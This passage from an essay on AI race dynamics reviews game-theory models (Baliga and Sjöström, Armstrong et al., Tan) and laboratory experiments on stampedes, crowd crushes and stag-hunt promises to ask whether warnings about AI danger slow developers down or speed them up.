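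Schelling found it surprisingly hard to derive this spiral of fear from rational calculation. In the simplest version, each side has some known chance of attacking for no good reason, through malice or by mistake. Peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side's chance of an unreasonable attack is 20%, both prefer to wait, and since both know this, their fear doesn't grow. If either side's chance is above 50%, both attack immediately. In this version, fear never builds up gradually. To make it do so, Schelling had to assume that people shoot out of nervousness, or that each side relies on an imperfect alarm system and sets it to go off more easily as its fear grows.

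*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a similar cut-off for a game in which each player is either normal, with stag-hunt preferences, or bad, and certain to take the aggressive action. With the developers' stag-hunt payoffs, the formula allows both to hold as long as neither puts the chance that the other is bad above 7/15, or 47%. This is equivalent to the 53% threshold, since each must think the other at least 53% likely to be normal. The trust must be mutual. If one developer is sure that its rival is normal, but the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the first developer is bad, the rival will race, and the first developer will foresee this and race as well.

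On these accounts, a small chance of meeting a determined racer does little harm. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that it can do a great deal of harm if players differ by degrees instead of coming in two kinds. They write about two countries deciding whether to build new weapons, but the same steps work for Race and Hold. If both hold, each gets 0. Racing costs a developer c, whatever its rival does, and brings a gain g if the rival holds. Holding while the rival races brings a loss d. Each developer knows its own c, which may include money, conscience and the danger it thinks it would be adding, but it does not know its rival's. If it puts the chance that its rival will race at p, it prefers to race when

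c < (1 − p) × g + p × d

Suppose d is 100, g is 5, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 90. About 6% of developers have a c below 5 and will race regardless of what others do. Every other developer knows it has a 6% chance of facing one of them. By the inequality, that chance is enough to make developers with a c of up to about 10 race as a precaution. The chance of facing a racer is then 11%, which makes developers with a c of up to 16 race, and so on. By the thirteenth step, the limit has passed 90 and every developer races.

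The developers reason through all of this before any of them moves. This is the stampede in formal terms. 94% of these developers would rather that everyone held, and they all know the odds, but the only equilibrium is one in which they all race. Making g smaller doesn't help unless it is zero. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the fear spreads to everyone if, for every value of c, the share of developers with a cost below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. If that condition fails and g is small enough, the fear can stop before it reaches everyone. The condition would fail if nearly all developers had a c between 50 and 90, because a developer with a c of 50 would then have hardly anyone below it to fear.

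The spread also requires each developer to be uncertain about the other's c. If one developer's c were common knowledge, and high enough, its rival would have no reason to race out of fear. Each developer therefore has a motive to tell the other how reluctant it is to race, but a developer eager to race would say the same.

### How talk can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström allow each player cheap talk before choosing, in the form of an announcement of either "Hawk" or "Dove". Eager developers can't be relied on to say Hawk while reluctant ones say Dove. Hearing Hawk would make the other developer race, so an eager developer would do better to say Dove, and the announcements would no longer show who is eager. A less obvious equilibrium does exist, and with the numbers above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give the following one.

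| Type of developer | Its cost of racing (c) | Share of developers | Announces | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 23 | 26% | Dove | races |
| Fairly tough | 23 to 35 | 13% | Hawk | holds if the other said Hawk, races if it said Dove |
| Normal | above 35 | 61% | Dove | holds if the other said Dove, races if it said Hawk |

Very tough developers and normal developers both say Dove, but very tough developers do it to lull their rivals, while normal developers mean it and want to avoid the extra races that saying Hawk would bring. Fairly tough developers care most about matching what their rival does, so they say Hawk. They give up many chances of a peaceful outcome, but they always know what will happen next. They race if the rival says Dove and hold back if the rival also says Hawk, since no developer bent on racing would have said Hawk.

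The chain of fear breaks because the fairly tough developers do not say Dove. After both developers have said Dove, each puts the chance that the other is very tough at 30%. By the inequality, racing is then the better choice only for a developer whose c is below about 33. Every normal developer has a c above 35, so none of them races. Without the announcements, normal developers would also have had to fear the fairly tough ones and would have joined the race.

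In this equilibrium both developers hold 39% of the time, whereas they never both hold if they cannot talk. About 32% of the time a very tough developer races while a normal one that trusted it holds, and in the remaining cases both race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of both holding approaches certainty as g shrinks towards zero, but in this example it does so slowly. When g is 0.1, so that only about one developer in 900 would race regardless, both hold 82% of the time.

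Developers may not arrive at this equilibrium. In another, both hold only about half the time even when g is tiny, and there is always one in which everybody ignores the announcements and races. Farrell and Rabin call this last kind of outcome "babbling" and think it far-fetched when the speaker has no reason to lie, but some speakers here do have a reason.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their model with historical examples of each kind of speaker, though these prove little. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, in which Britain and Germany would both stop building battleships. Germany responded like a hawk, and the arms race continued. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of keeping it. The 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests may have been an agreement between two sincere doves.

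### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talking gets developers to hold back only if few of them would race regardless and the gain from racing when another holds back is small. This is the condition AI developers seem least likely to meet. A developer that doubts the danger will race regardless, and so will one that expects the winner to take the whole market. Baliga and Sjöström say that when moving first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, and their results about talking no longer apply.

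Their equilibrium also requires some developers to say Hawk. The leaders who backed Amodei's call for pacing all said Dove, and in the model any of them could be normal or very tough. The lack of Hawk messages doesn't prove that the messages are uninformative, because when g is 0.1 only about 1% of developers would say Hawk. But there would also be no Hawk messages if everyone said Dove and nobody listened.

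In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a player's c gives no information about anyone else's. This fits traits such as a chief executive's vanity or a company's debts, but the danger of advanced AI is a single fact about the world that all developers are trying to estimate. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. Two countries do not know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and each gets its own slightly inaccurate evidence. A country whose evidence only just points to a stag hunt worries that its rival's evidence points to a prisoner's dilemma, so it refuses to cooperate. A country with slightly stronger evidence of a stag hunt worries about facing such a rival, so it may refuse too, and the same worry can then arise for countries with still stronger evidence. In the paper's main examples, where not cooperating is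 risk-dominant in the stag hunt, neither country ever cooperates, even if both are certain that they are in a stag hunt and each is certain that the other is certain.

Talking often fails to fix this. Acharya and Ramsay prove that it changes nothing when only one country can speak and has a limited list of things to say. The developers' stag hunt only just meets the conditions for that result, because racing is risk-dominant by half a point. When both countries can speak, choosing between two messages, their proof that talk fails covers only cases where a country gives up very little by turning on a cooperator. In the developers' stag hunt, the 7 would have to be less than a seventh of the 8. The proof therefore leaves open whether two developers talking to each other could succeed, and Acharya and Ramsay say they have no general result.

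Their pessimism also depends on the payoffs staying the same however strongly the evidence points to a stag hunt. In the two-developer model, holding becomes more attractive as the danger grows. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who found conditions under which players who see their shared payoffs with a little noise each make the risk-dominant choice. If those conditions held for the developers, and p2 were always 20 points above p1, both would race until p1 reached about 51%, although the game becomes a stag hunt at 43%. Above 51%, both would hold without any promises. A warning could therefore produce restraint by itself if its evidence moved every developer's estimate well past the point where mutual restraint first makes sense, but agreement that the danger is serious would not be enough.

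In all the games so far, the developers choose at the same moment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let one player move first while the other watches. With the developers' stag-hunt payoffs, a willing developer that goes first should hold unless it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is above 83%. When both moved at once, the limit was 47%. Holding is less risky for the first developer because a normal rival that sees it hold will hold too, and racing gains it less because the rival will race in reply. If there is a one in five chance that the rival mistakes holding for racing, the limit falls only to 79%. But the first developer has to actually slow down, visibly to its rival, before it knows what the rival will do.

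## How a warning can create distrust or speed up the race

A developer that finds evidence of danger can show it to its rivals and ask them to slow down. But the rivals know that the developer would gain from their slowing down even if the evidence were weak. They may suspect the warning is a trick, and then they will be less willing to believe the next one.

### When rivals suspect the evidence

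*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, analyses this suspicion. In the paper, two competing labs each have a private early warning system, such as tests for dangerous behaviour in their own models. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

The labs set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both labs would be better off if both started the project at a 10% risk. A lab that starts alone loses ground, so each waits until its own tests point to 40%. If the tests point to 30%, neither acts, and each may take the other's inaction to mean that the other found nothing. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that what a system does depends on what it was doing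 before, as a heavy crate takes a harder push to start moving than to keep moving. Similarly, it could take stronger evidence to make two racing labs careful than to keep two careful labs careful.

The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. The lab announces in advance that it will run one test, which always detects real danger and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the alarm goes off, the rival should raise its estimate to 71%. Now suppose the lab runs ten such tests in private and shows only the most alarming result. Even if there is no danger, it will get at least one false alarm 65% of the time, so the same alarm should raise the rival's estimate only to 28%. An honest lab has the same problem if its rival can't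 tell how many tests it ran.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself, because the lab giving the warning then has little to gain by exaggerating. This is a problem for a lab that is far ahead, because it will probably encounter a new danger first, when its rivals have no comparable model to test. Letting rivals test one another's models might help. The paper also assesses whether labs could game existing early warning systems and offers a simple way to score warnings.

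Many people outside the labs already see the warnings as self-serving. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* contrasts the warnings with the money the companies are raising, and cites a report that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with the tobacco executives of 1953, who responded to findings about smoking by asking for more research. In September 2026, critics responded to the calls for pacing with accusations of hype and cartel-building.

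The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, replies to such suspicions in "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?" It points out that executives' motives have no bearing on how dangerous the machines are. This is a good answer for anyone who can examine the arguments directly. But a rival lab that sees one alarming test result on a model it can't inspect has to rely partly on the word of the lab that ran the test, so that lab's motives matter.

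*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models how a loss of trust can lead to disaster. Two firms advance a technology that causes a disaster if the leader pushes it past some threshold. Trust means each firm's confidence that the other is rational. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, they stop immediately in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A warning that made each firm think the other reckless or devious could therefore move them from intermediate trust, where they might have stopped, to low trust.

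Better monitoring may not repair the damage. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing.

### When developers learn how close they are

A lab that warns about a dangerous skill in its unreleased model also reveals that it has a model with that skill. Its rivals then learn something about their place in the race, which can change how much risk they take.

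*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, a rival's working AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

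In a race between two teams with e at 1 and μ at 2, if neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Cutting its safety level by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But the team would already win half the time, and in those cases the cut would add a point to the risk of disaster, so it would gain nothing overall.

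If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, or half its capability here. Weak teams take few precautions because they would probably lose otherwise. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a capability of 1.5 and a rival at 1.0 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5 and scores 1.0. The rival could match that score only by taking no precautions, and then its AI would certainly cause a disaster.

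| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

Public knowledge makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster is 0% when they know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing.

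Whether sharing information raises the risk depends on the parameters. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both, so public knowledge helps. With five teams and the original parameters, the risk is 60% when no team knows any capability, and 67% whether each knows only its own or all are public. In that case, adding competitors does far more harm than adding information. Total ignorance is the safest case but also the least realistic today. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can measure their own models on benchmarks, so they know their own capability at least roughly.

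In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They write about two states, and measure how reliably a lead brings victory by the race's *decisiveness*, m. If state 1 scores k₁ and state 2 scores k₂, state 1 wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, and then one drops half of its precautions, which raises its score by 0.5. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if m is 1, but to 95% if m is 6. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, so even close rivals have little reason to cut corners.

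Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case where losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and there public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness (m) passes 6. They expect races to be less decisive early on than near the end, and more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily on speed. Frontier AI is probably closer to the later stage, because developers mostly build each model by improving on the last.

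Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented the build-up. With Sputnik, evidence of a real achievement sped up the race. After the Soviet Union put the satellite into orbit, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own programme and launched one four months later. South Africa avoided a race by building six nuclear weapons in secret.

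These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. Khrushchev's boast was false, so it shows the harm of lying better than the harm of secrecy. The researchers also acknowledge that the satellite race carried less shared danger than many other technology races.

None of this shows that people should keep quiet about danger. In both models, every party already knows exactly how much risk it adds by cutting corners, and it learns only about capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that safety rises or stays the same when states come to see a disaster as worse, whatever they know about each other's capabilities.

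Ideally, a lab would warn its rivals about the danger without revealing how far ahead it was, but this is hard because a convincing test result has to describe the model tested. The early-warning paper's advice makes this harder, because rivals close enough to check a warning may also be close enough to win by cutting corners. A lab's warning may therefore be most believable when revealing its progress is most risky.

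### When a warning advertises the prize

If AI could overpower humanity, whoever controlled it could presumably overpower everyone else. A warning that AI could overpower humanity can therefore draw attention to the power its controller would have.

Suppose a warning persuades the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma that racing is much more dangerous than they had thought, with p1 at 50% and p2 at 70%. If a sole winner still gets 100, they are now in a stag hunt. But if the warning also persuades them that a sole winner would get 200, a lone racer expects 100, compared with 57 for holding. The larger prize offsets the added danger, and they are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

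The effect of a warning depends on who would get the extra value. If the warning also doubled the developers' expected value of a tie from 60 to 120, holding together would bring them 114 each. That is more than the 100 for racing alone, so they would be in a stag hunt after all. Telling developers that AI will be enormously valuable to everyone is therefore much less harmful than telling them that it will belong to whoever gets there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's version of the second message, that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". In their model, states that expect to lose more from a rival's victory take fewer precautions, whether the reason is hatred of the rival or the power of the technology.

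Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe may have no deterrent effect once a race is under way. Suppose a developer believes that its rival is about to deploy AGI, that the chance of catastrophe is p whoever deploys first, and that both would lose D in a catastrophe. With the prizes from the two-developer model, deploying first is worth 100(1 − p) − pD and letting the rival go first is worth 20(1 − p) − pD. D cancels out of the difference, which is 80(1 − p), so a worse catastrophe would not change the developer's choice. Tan's model is more elaborate, with developers choosing when to deploy as the value of AGI fluctuates, but the loss from catastrophe cancels for the same reason.

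A larger D does lower the expected payoff of racing. Tan finds that the "suicide region", where developers deploy despite expecting to lose by it, grows with D. Tan also expects "warning shots", AI disasters short of human extinction, to fail as deterrents because the winner would still take everything. In this model, a warning that raised both the danger and the prize could only encourage developers to go faster.

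The argument depends on the rival deploying no matter what. Tan distinguishes this from the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which each side can still choose restraint before the race begins and enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. If a warning might also stop the rival, the developer can compare a race with a joint slowdown that makes catastrophe less likely, rather than comparing two ways of reaching the same catastrophe, so D matters again. Tan's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that warnings will work on a developer that expects its rivals to deploy regardless, but a weaker one when the parties can still negotiate.

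People can also encourage a race by describing AI development as one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including skimping on safety and a greater risk of conflict. It also explores ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. The narrative could do harm even if it were false. A government that constantly hears that its rival is determined to win will think the rival more likely to race, and in a stag hunt that is enough to make it race too. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from Cambridge University that warns that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling.

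Some evidence suggests that this talk has influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, shaped the Biden administration's view of AI as a race with China. American policy then focused on restricting China's access to chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that companies and governments use the race to argue that nations must give up safety oversight to win. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

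It is harder to show that the talk caused the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that the talk also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI. Most people who talk about beating China also want to go faster, so they are not issuing warnings in the sense used here. But like those who do, they assume that AI could become extremely powerful. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, itself a warning, accepts that the mere possibility of an AI revolution could set off an arms race.

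One version of this complaint is that early warnings about superintelligence helped to create the companies now racing to build it. Altman supported this view in a February 2023 post, writing that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start. In 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman gave Musk a short version of Tan's argument, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

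Altman's post may have been partly a joke at a critic's expense, though, and founders' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence about what would have happened without the warnings. Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of superintelligence. Google also had a large research group by then, and the success of neural networks at recognising images in 2012 had given every big technology company a commercial reason to invest. The warnings probably influenced who founded some of the leading labs, and perhaps when, but someone would probably have built such labs without them.

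### What silence would cost

Withholding warnings may also be risky, because developers that have never heard a convincing one may not know that they have anything to coordinate about. Even developers that trust each other completely will race until they believe that a lone racer is dangerous enough, and somebody has to give them evidence of that danger.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise cannot sustain joint pacing at low risks, no matter how quickly they see each other's progress. If they see that progress only after a delay, racing remains an equilibrium even at high risks, so a high risk makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Firms in the model know the true risk, but real firms must act on estimates, and one that underestimates the danger may race when it could have paced.

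Waiting for a disaster to convince people, instead of warning them, would be dangerous. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that if a smaller AI disaster did lead humanity to shut down the race, it would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. The disaster could also leave governments less able to respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. Dealing with the pandemic might leave governments little time to regulate AI, while developers carried on at nearly their usual speed.

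## Experiments on crowds, coordination games and shared danger

The arguments so far come mostly from models whose players reason well and know the payoffs, though real people often do neither. Psychologists and economists have tested well over a thousand people in laboratory versions of the same situations, usually with small sums of money at stake, and some of the results contradict the models.

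### Escaping through a narrow exit

In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz published an experiment that simulated a stampede. Groups of 15 to 21 people each held a string tied to a cone inside a large glass bottle. Water rose from the bottom of the bottle, and the neck let out only one cone at a time. If several people pulled at once, their cones jammed the neck and none came out.

Mintz paid people in some groups a little money if they got their cones out dry and fined them if their cones got wet. He offered other groups no money and presented the task as a test of how well they could cooperate. Serious jams occurred in more than half of the trials with prizes and fines, but in none of the cooperative trials. In some of the trials without money, Mintz had accomplices scream to stir up excitement, and there were still no serious jams.

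A stampede therefore does not require terror. In the experiment, stakes of a few cents were enough to produce one, while screaming alone was not. When the bottle's neck is clear, it makes sense to wait one's turn because everyone can get their cone out in time. Once a few people pull out of turn, anyone who keeps waiting is likely to end up with a wet cone. These incentives are roughly those of a stag hunt, and they support the stampede analogy's assumption that people run because of what they expect others to do.

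Harold Kelley and colleagues (1965) threatened small groups with an electric shock. To avoid it, each member had to escape before time ran out, through an exit that took one person at a time. A smaller proportion escaped when the threatened penalty was worse or the group was larger. More escaped when participants could show the others that they were willing to wait.

This is probably the closest laboratory evidence for the analogy's second claim, that a different signal can work where a warning fails. The participants already knew about the shock, and the new signal gave them some of the information they lacked about who was about to rush the exit.

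The result about the penalty is easier to misread because only people who failed to get out received the shock, so a stronger shock made it worse to be last. For AI developers, that corresponds to a heavier loss from falling behind, not to a catastrophe that would also hit the winner. Kelley's participants also gained nothing from leaving first except getting out. A person who waited lost nothing if the queue moved quickly enough, whereas a developer that waits may lose a market.

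### Why people at the back keep pushing

Fruin (1993), in *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, found that most crowd disasters involve a lack of communication from front to back, a difference from the idealised stampede that matters for warnings. People at the rear, who have room to move, press forward while those at the front are in severe distress. When the front ranks collapse, the space they leave can look like progress from behind, so the people behind press harder.

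At about seven people per square metre, a crowd behaves almost like a fluid. Shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more. Nearly all the deaths come from compression that stops people breathing, not from the trampling that newspapers report. Security staff at the front often urge people not to push, but Fruin considers this ineffective once a serious crush is under way. Most people who can hear the instruction no longer control their movements, and it doesn't reach those who could obey it because they are too far away.

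In 1991 nine people died at the bottom of a staircase at the City University of New York, where a crowd was arriving for a celebrity basketball game. The doors at the bottom opened only outwards, towards the people on the stairs. Police in the street had not set up communication with the security staff inside and did not know what was happening, although they could have seen the stairs from where they stood.

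Fruin's remedies depend on somebody seeing the whole crowd and reaching the people who can still stop. Staff watch the entrances and pressure points from a control room, slow arrivals before the density becomes dangerous, and open several routes away from the crush. Announcements must explain both the emergency and what people should do. At the back of a queue, "people are being crushed" would be better than silence, but "Stay where you are, the doors are shut" would be more useful.

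In a crush of this kind, a person at the back loses very little by stopping, since nobody is about to run over them. They push because they do not know the consequences, so accurate information could be enough to stop them. In the idealised stampede, the runners know the danger but still can't stop safely. AI companies have elements of both. Their chief executives know the warnings well, but some of the pressure on them comes from investors, customers and politicians who may know much less. A warning might do more good among those people than among rival developers.

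Much popular thinking about stampedes comes from physics. *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) reports a computer simulation with no human participants. It treats people as particles that try to keep their distance and rub against each other when they touch. When 200 simulated pedestrians left a room through a door one metre wide, they got out sooner as the speed they aimed for rose, up to about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, they formed arches across the door and took longer. In the model, waiting could also make people impatient, and their pushing then lengthened the wait.

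The evidence for this "faster-is-slower" effect in human crowds is mixed, though the effect is an attractive picture of an AI race in which everyone's haste delays the benefits. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, report that later experiments have sometimes confirmed the effect and sometimes contradicted it. In one experiment, participants told to leave forcefully but not aggressively got through the exit considerably more efficiently than patient ones. Helbing and colleagues had acknowledged that they could find no suitable data on escape panics to test the model quantitatively.

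Haghani and Ronchi also object to the word "panic". They found that some of the works Helbing and colleagues cited for it reach nearly the opposite conclusion. One is titled *The myth of panic*. Another studied the deaths of 11 people outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979 and found no sign of a stampede. Most of the competition there came from people trying to get out of the crush. Fruin adds that fans outside had heard a warm-up band and thought the concert had begun, and that only two doors were open.

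Fruin notes that people who flee are usually reacting reasonably to what they believe, and often help each other. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* finds that being with familiar people calms people and makes them less likely to flee. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), which also simulates escapes and takes the physicists' approach, does not assume that people in emergencies behave ruthlessly, although it says they sometimes do.

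None of this fixes bad incentives. Fruin distinguishes flight from a "craze", a competitive rush for something valuable. For example, 19 people died in Bangkok when a crowd of 3,000 pressed through a gate to collect free food. An AI race driven by fear of a rival is more like flight, and one driven by the prize is more like a craze. Telling people in a craze that nobody is chasing them would not give them a reason to slow down.

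### Promises between two players

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, used 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester to test Aumann's argument that promises in a stag hunt carry no information. Each volunteer played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. In half the sessions, both players first typed what they intended to choose, knowing they could choose differently.

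The researchers compared two slightly different games. In both, players who hunted stag together got 1,000 points each, and a player who hunted stag alone got nothing. In the first game, a player who hunted hare got 800 points whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead them. In the second, a hare hunter got 700 points if the other player also hunted hare and 900 if the other hunted stag. A hare hunter in that game gained by falsely promising to hunt stag, as a developer that intends to race would gain by falsely promising not to.

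Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly hunted hare. With messages, most players in both games promised to hunt stag. In the first game, both players promised stag 148 times, and both kept their word 137 times, or 93%. In the second game, which changed two of the payoffs by 100 points, both promised stag 130 times, but both kept their word only 32 times, or 25%.

Talk still helped a little in the second game, raising the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag from 5.5% to 18.5%. But the share in which only one player hunted stag also rose, from 27% to 47%. A developer that slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same similarly risks slowing down alone.

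Charness got a very different result in Barcelona, with 252 participants across all the treatments. In the main treatment, one player wrote down an intended choice on paper, the other read it, and both then chose. Charness used three stag hunts, in all of which a false promise would benefit the sender. Both players hunted stag in 86% of the games with messages and in 16% of those without.

The table compares the results. "Trust needed" is the minimum probability that the partner will hunt stag for hunting stag to be the better choice. It is 53% for the developers' stag hunt.

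| Experiment | Who sends a message | Trust needed | Both cooperate without messages | Both cooperate with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, no gain from a false promise | both | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, some gain from a false promise | both | 87.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three stag hunts | one | 67% to 87.5% | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, sender chooses before writing | one | 83% | 13% | 38% |
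| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | one | no level is enough | not tested | 2% |

Payoffs do not explain why the Manchester and Barcelona results differ. Charness had 24 of the participants play Clark and colleagues' second game with the same payoffs, but with one written message instead of two typed ones. Both players chose stag 84% of the time.

An earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, in a game like Manchester's first, found that messages from both players worked better than a message from one, by 90% to 53%. This counts against the explanation that two simultaneous promises are harder to interpret than one. Mixed messages also explain little, because when players in Manchester's second game promised stag and then hunted hare, their partners had announced hare only 26% of the time. A handwritten promise may feel more binding than one made with a keystroke. Charness suggests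 that students in the two places may also have held different beliefs about each other, but reaches no firm conclusion.

Beliefs of that kind can confirm themselves. Each group behaved sensibly towards the people it had met. Given how others played, a selfish player in Manchester's second game did best by promising stag and always hunting hare, while one in Barcelona did best by promising stag and keeping the promise.

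The order of events also mattered. When everybody knew the sender had chosen before writing the message, the results varied widely between groups of six. Two groups hunted stag almost always, two soon hunted hare almost always, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. When the choice has already been made, the reader may be more aware that the message could be self-serving, although logically the order should make no difference because the sender has the same reason to lie either way. This is worrying in the case of AI developers, which commit money to chips and data centres long before they talk publicly about their next model. A rival may take a promise to slow down as a statement about plans the company has already settled.

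The clearest result in the table is from the prisoner's dilemma, where senders promised to cooperate in 79% of the games, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. Their partners were about as sceptical as this warranted. Participants used the same writing materials as in the stag hunts, so good faith in one game did not guarantee it in the other.

Removing the temptation to lie doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues also tried a stag hunt in which a player who meant to hunt hare wanted the partner to hunt hare too. Promises became far more reliable, but players announced stag only about half the time. Many used their messages to agree on hare, which paid nearly as much and carried less risk. Developers that believed each other completely could likewise agree to keep racing if they thought mutual restraint was only slightly better.

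### When one low choice is enough

A bigger group better represents a race with several developers. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, put 252 students into groups of nine and had each student choose a number from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds. In one of their games, a player's earnings depended on their own number and the lowest number anyone in the group chose. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

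If the other eight players choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all eight choose 7 is above 50%. If they choose independently, each must be more than about 92% likely to choose 7. In the sessions without messages, about 80% of the players chose 7 in the first round. At that rate, eight players choosing independently would all choose 7 only 17% of the time. In three of the four sessions, one person chose 1 in the first round, and the others quickly lowered their numbers.

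In eight further sessions, the players first sent each other the number they planned to choose. Most of the group ended up choosing 7 in six of these sessions, but in none of the four sessions without messages. Average earnings over the eight rounds were $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without, out of a possible $10.40. The messages mostly worked even though Aumann's objection applies to this game, since players always want the others to choose high numbers.

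In the other two sessions, cooperation broke down. Many players kept announcing 7 but chose a lower number. In one session with messages, average earnings were $3.90, less than in any session without messages. Failed communication can leave a group worse off than no communication, because some people act on promises that others have stopped keeping.

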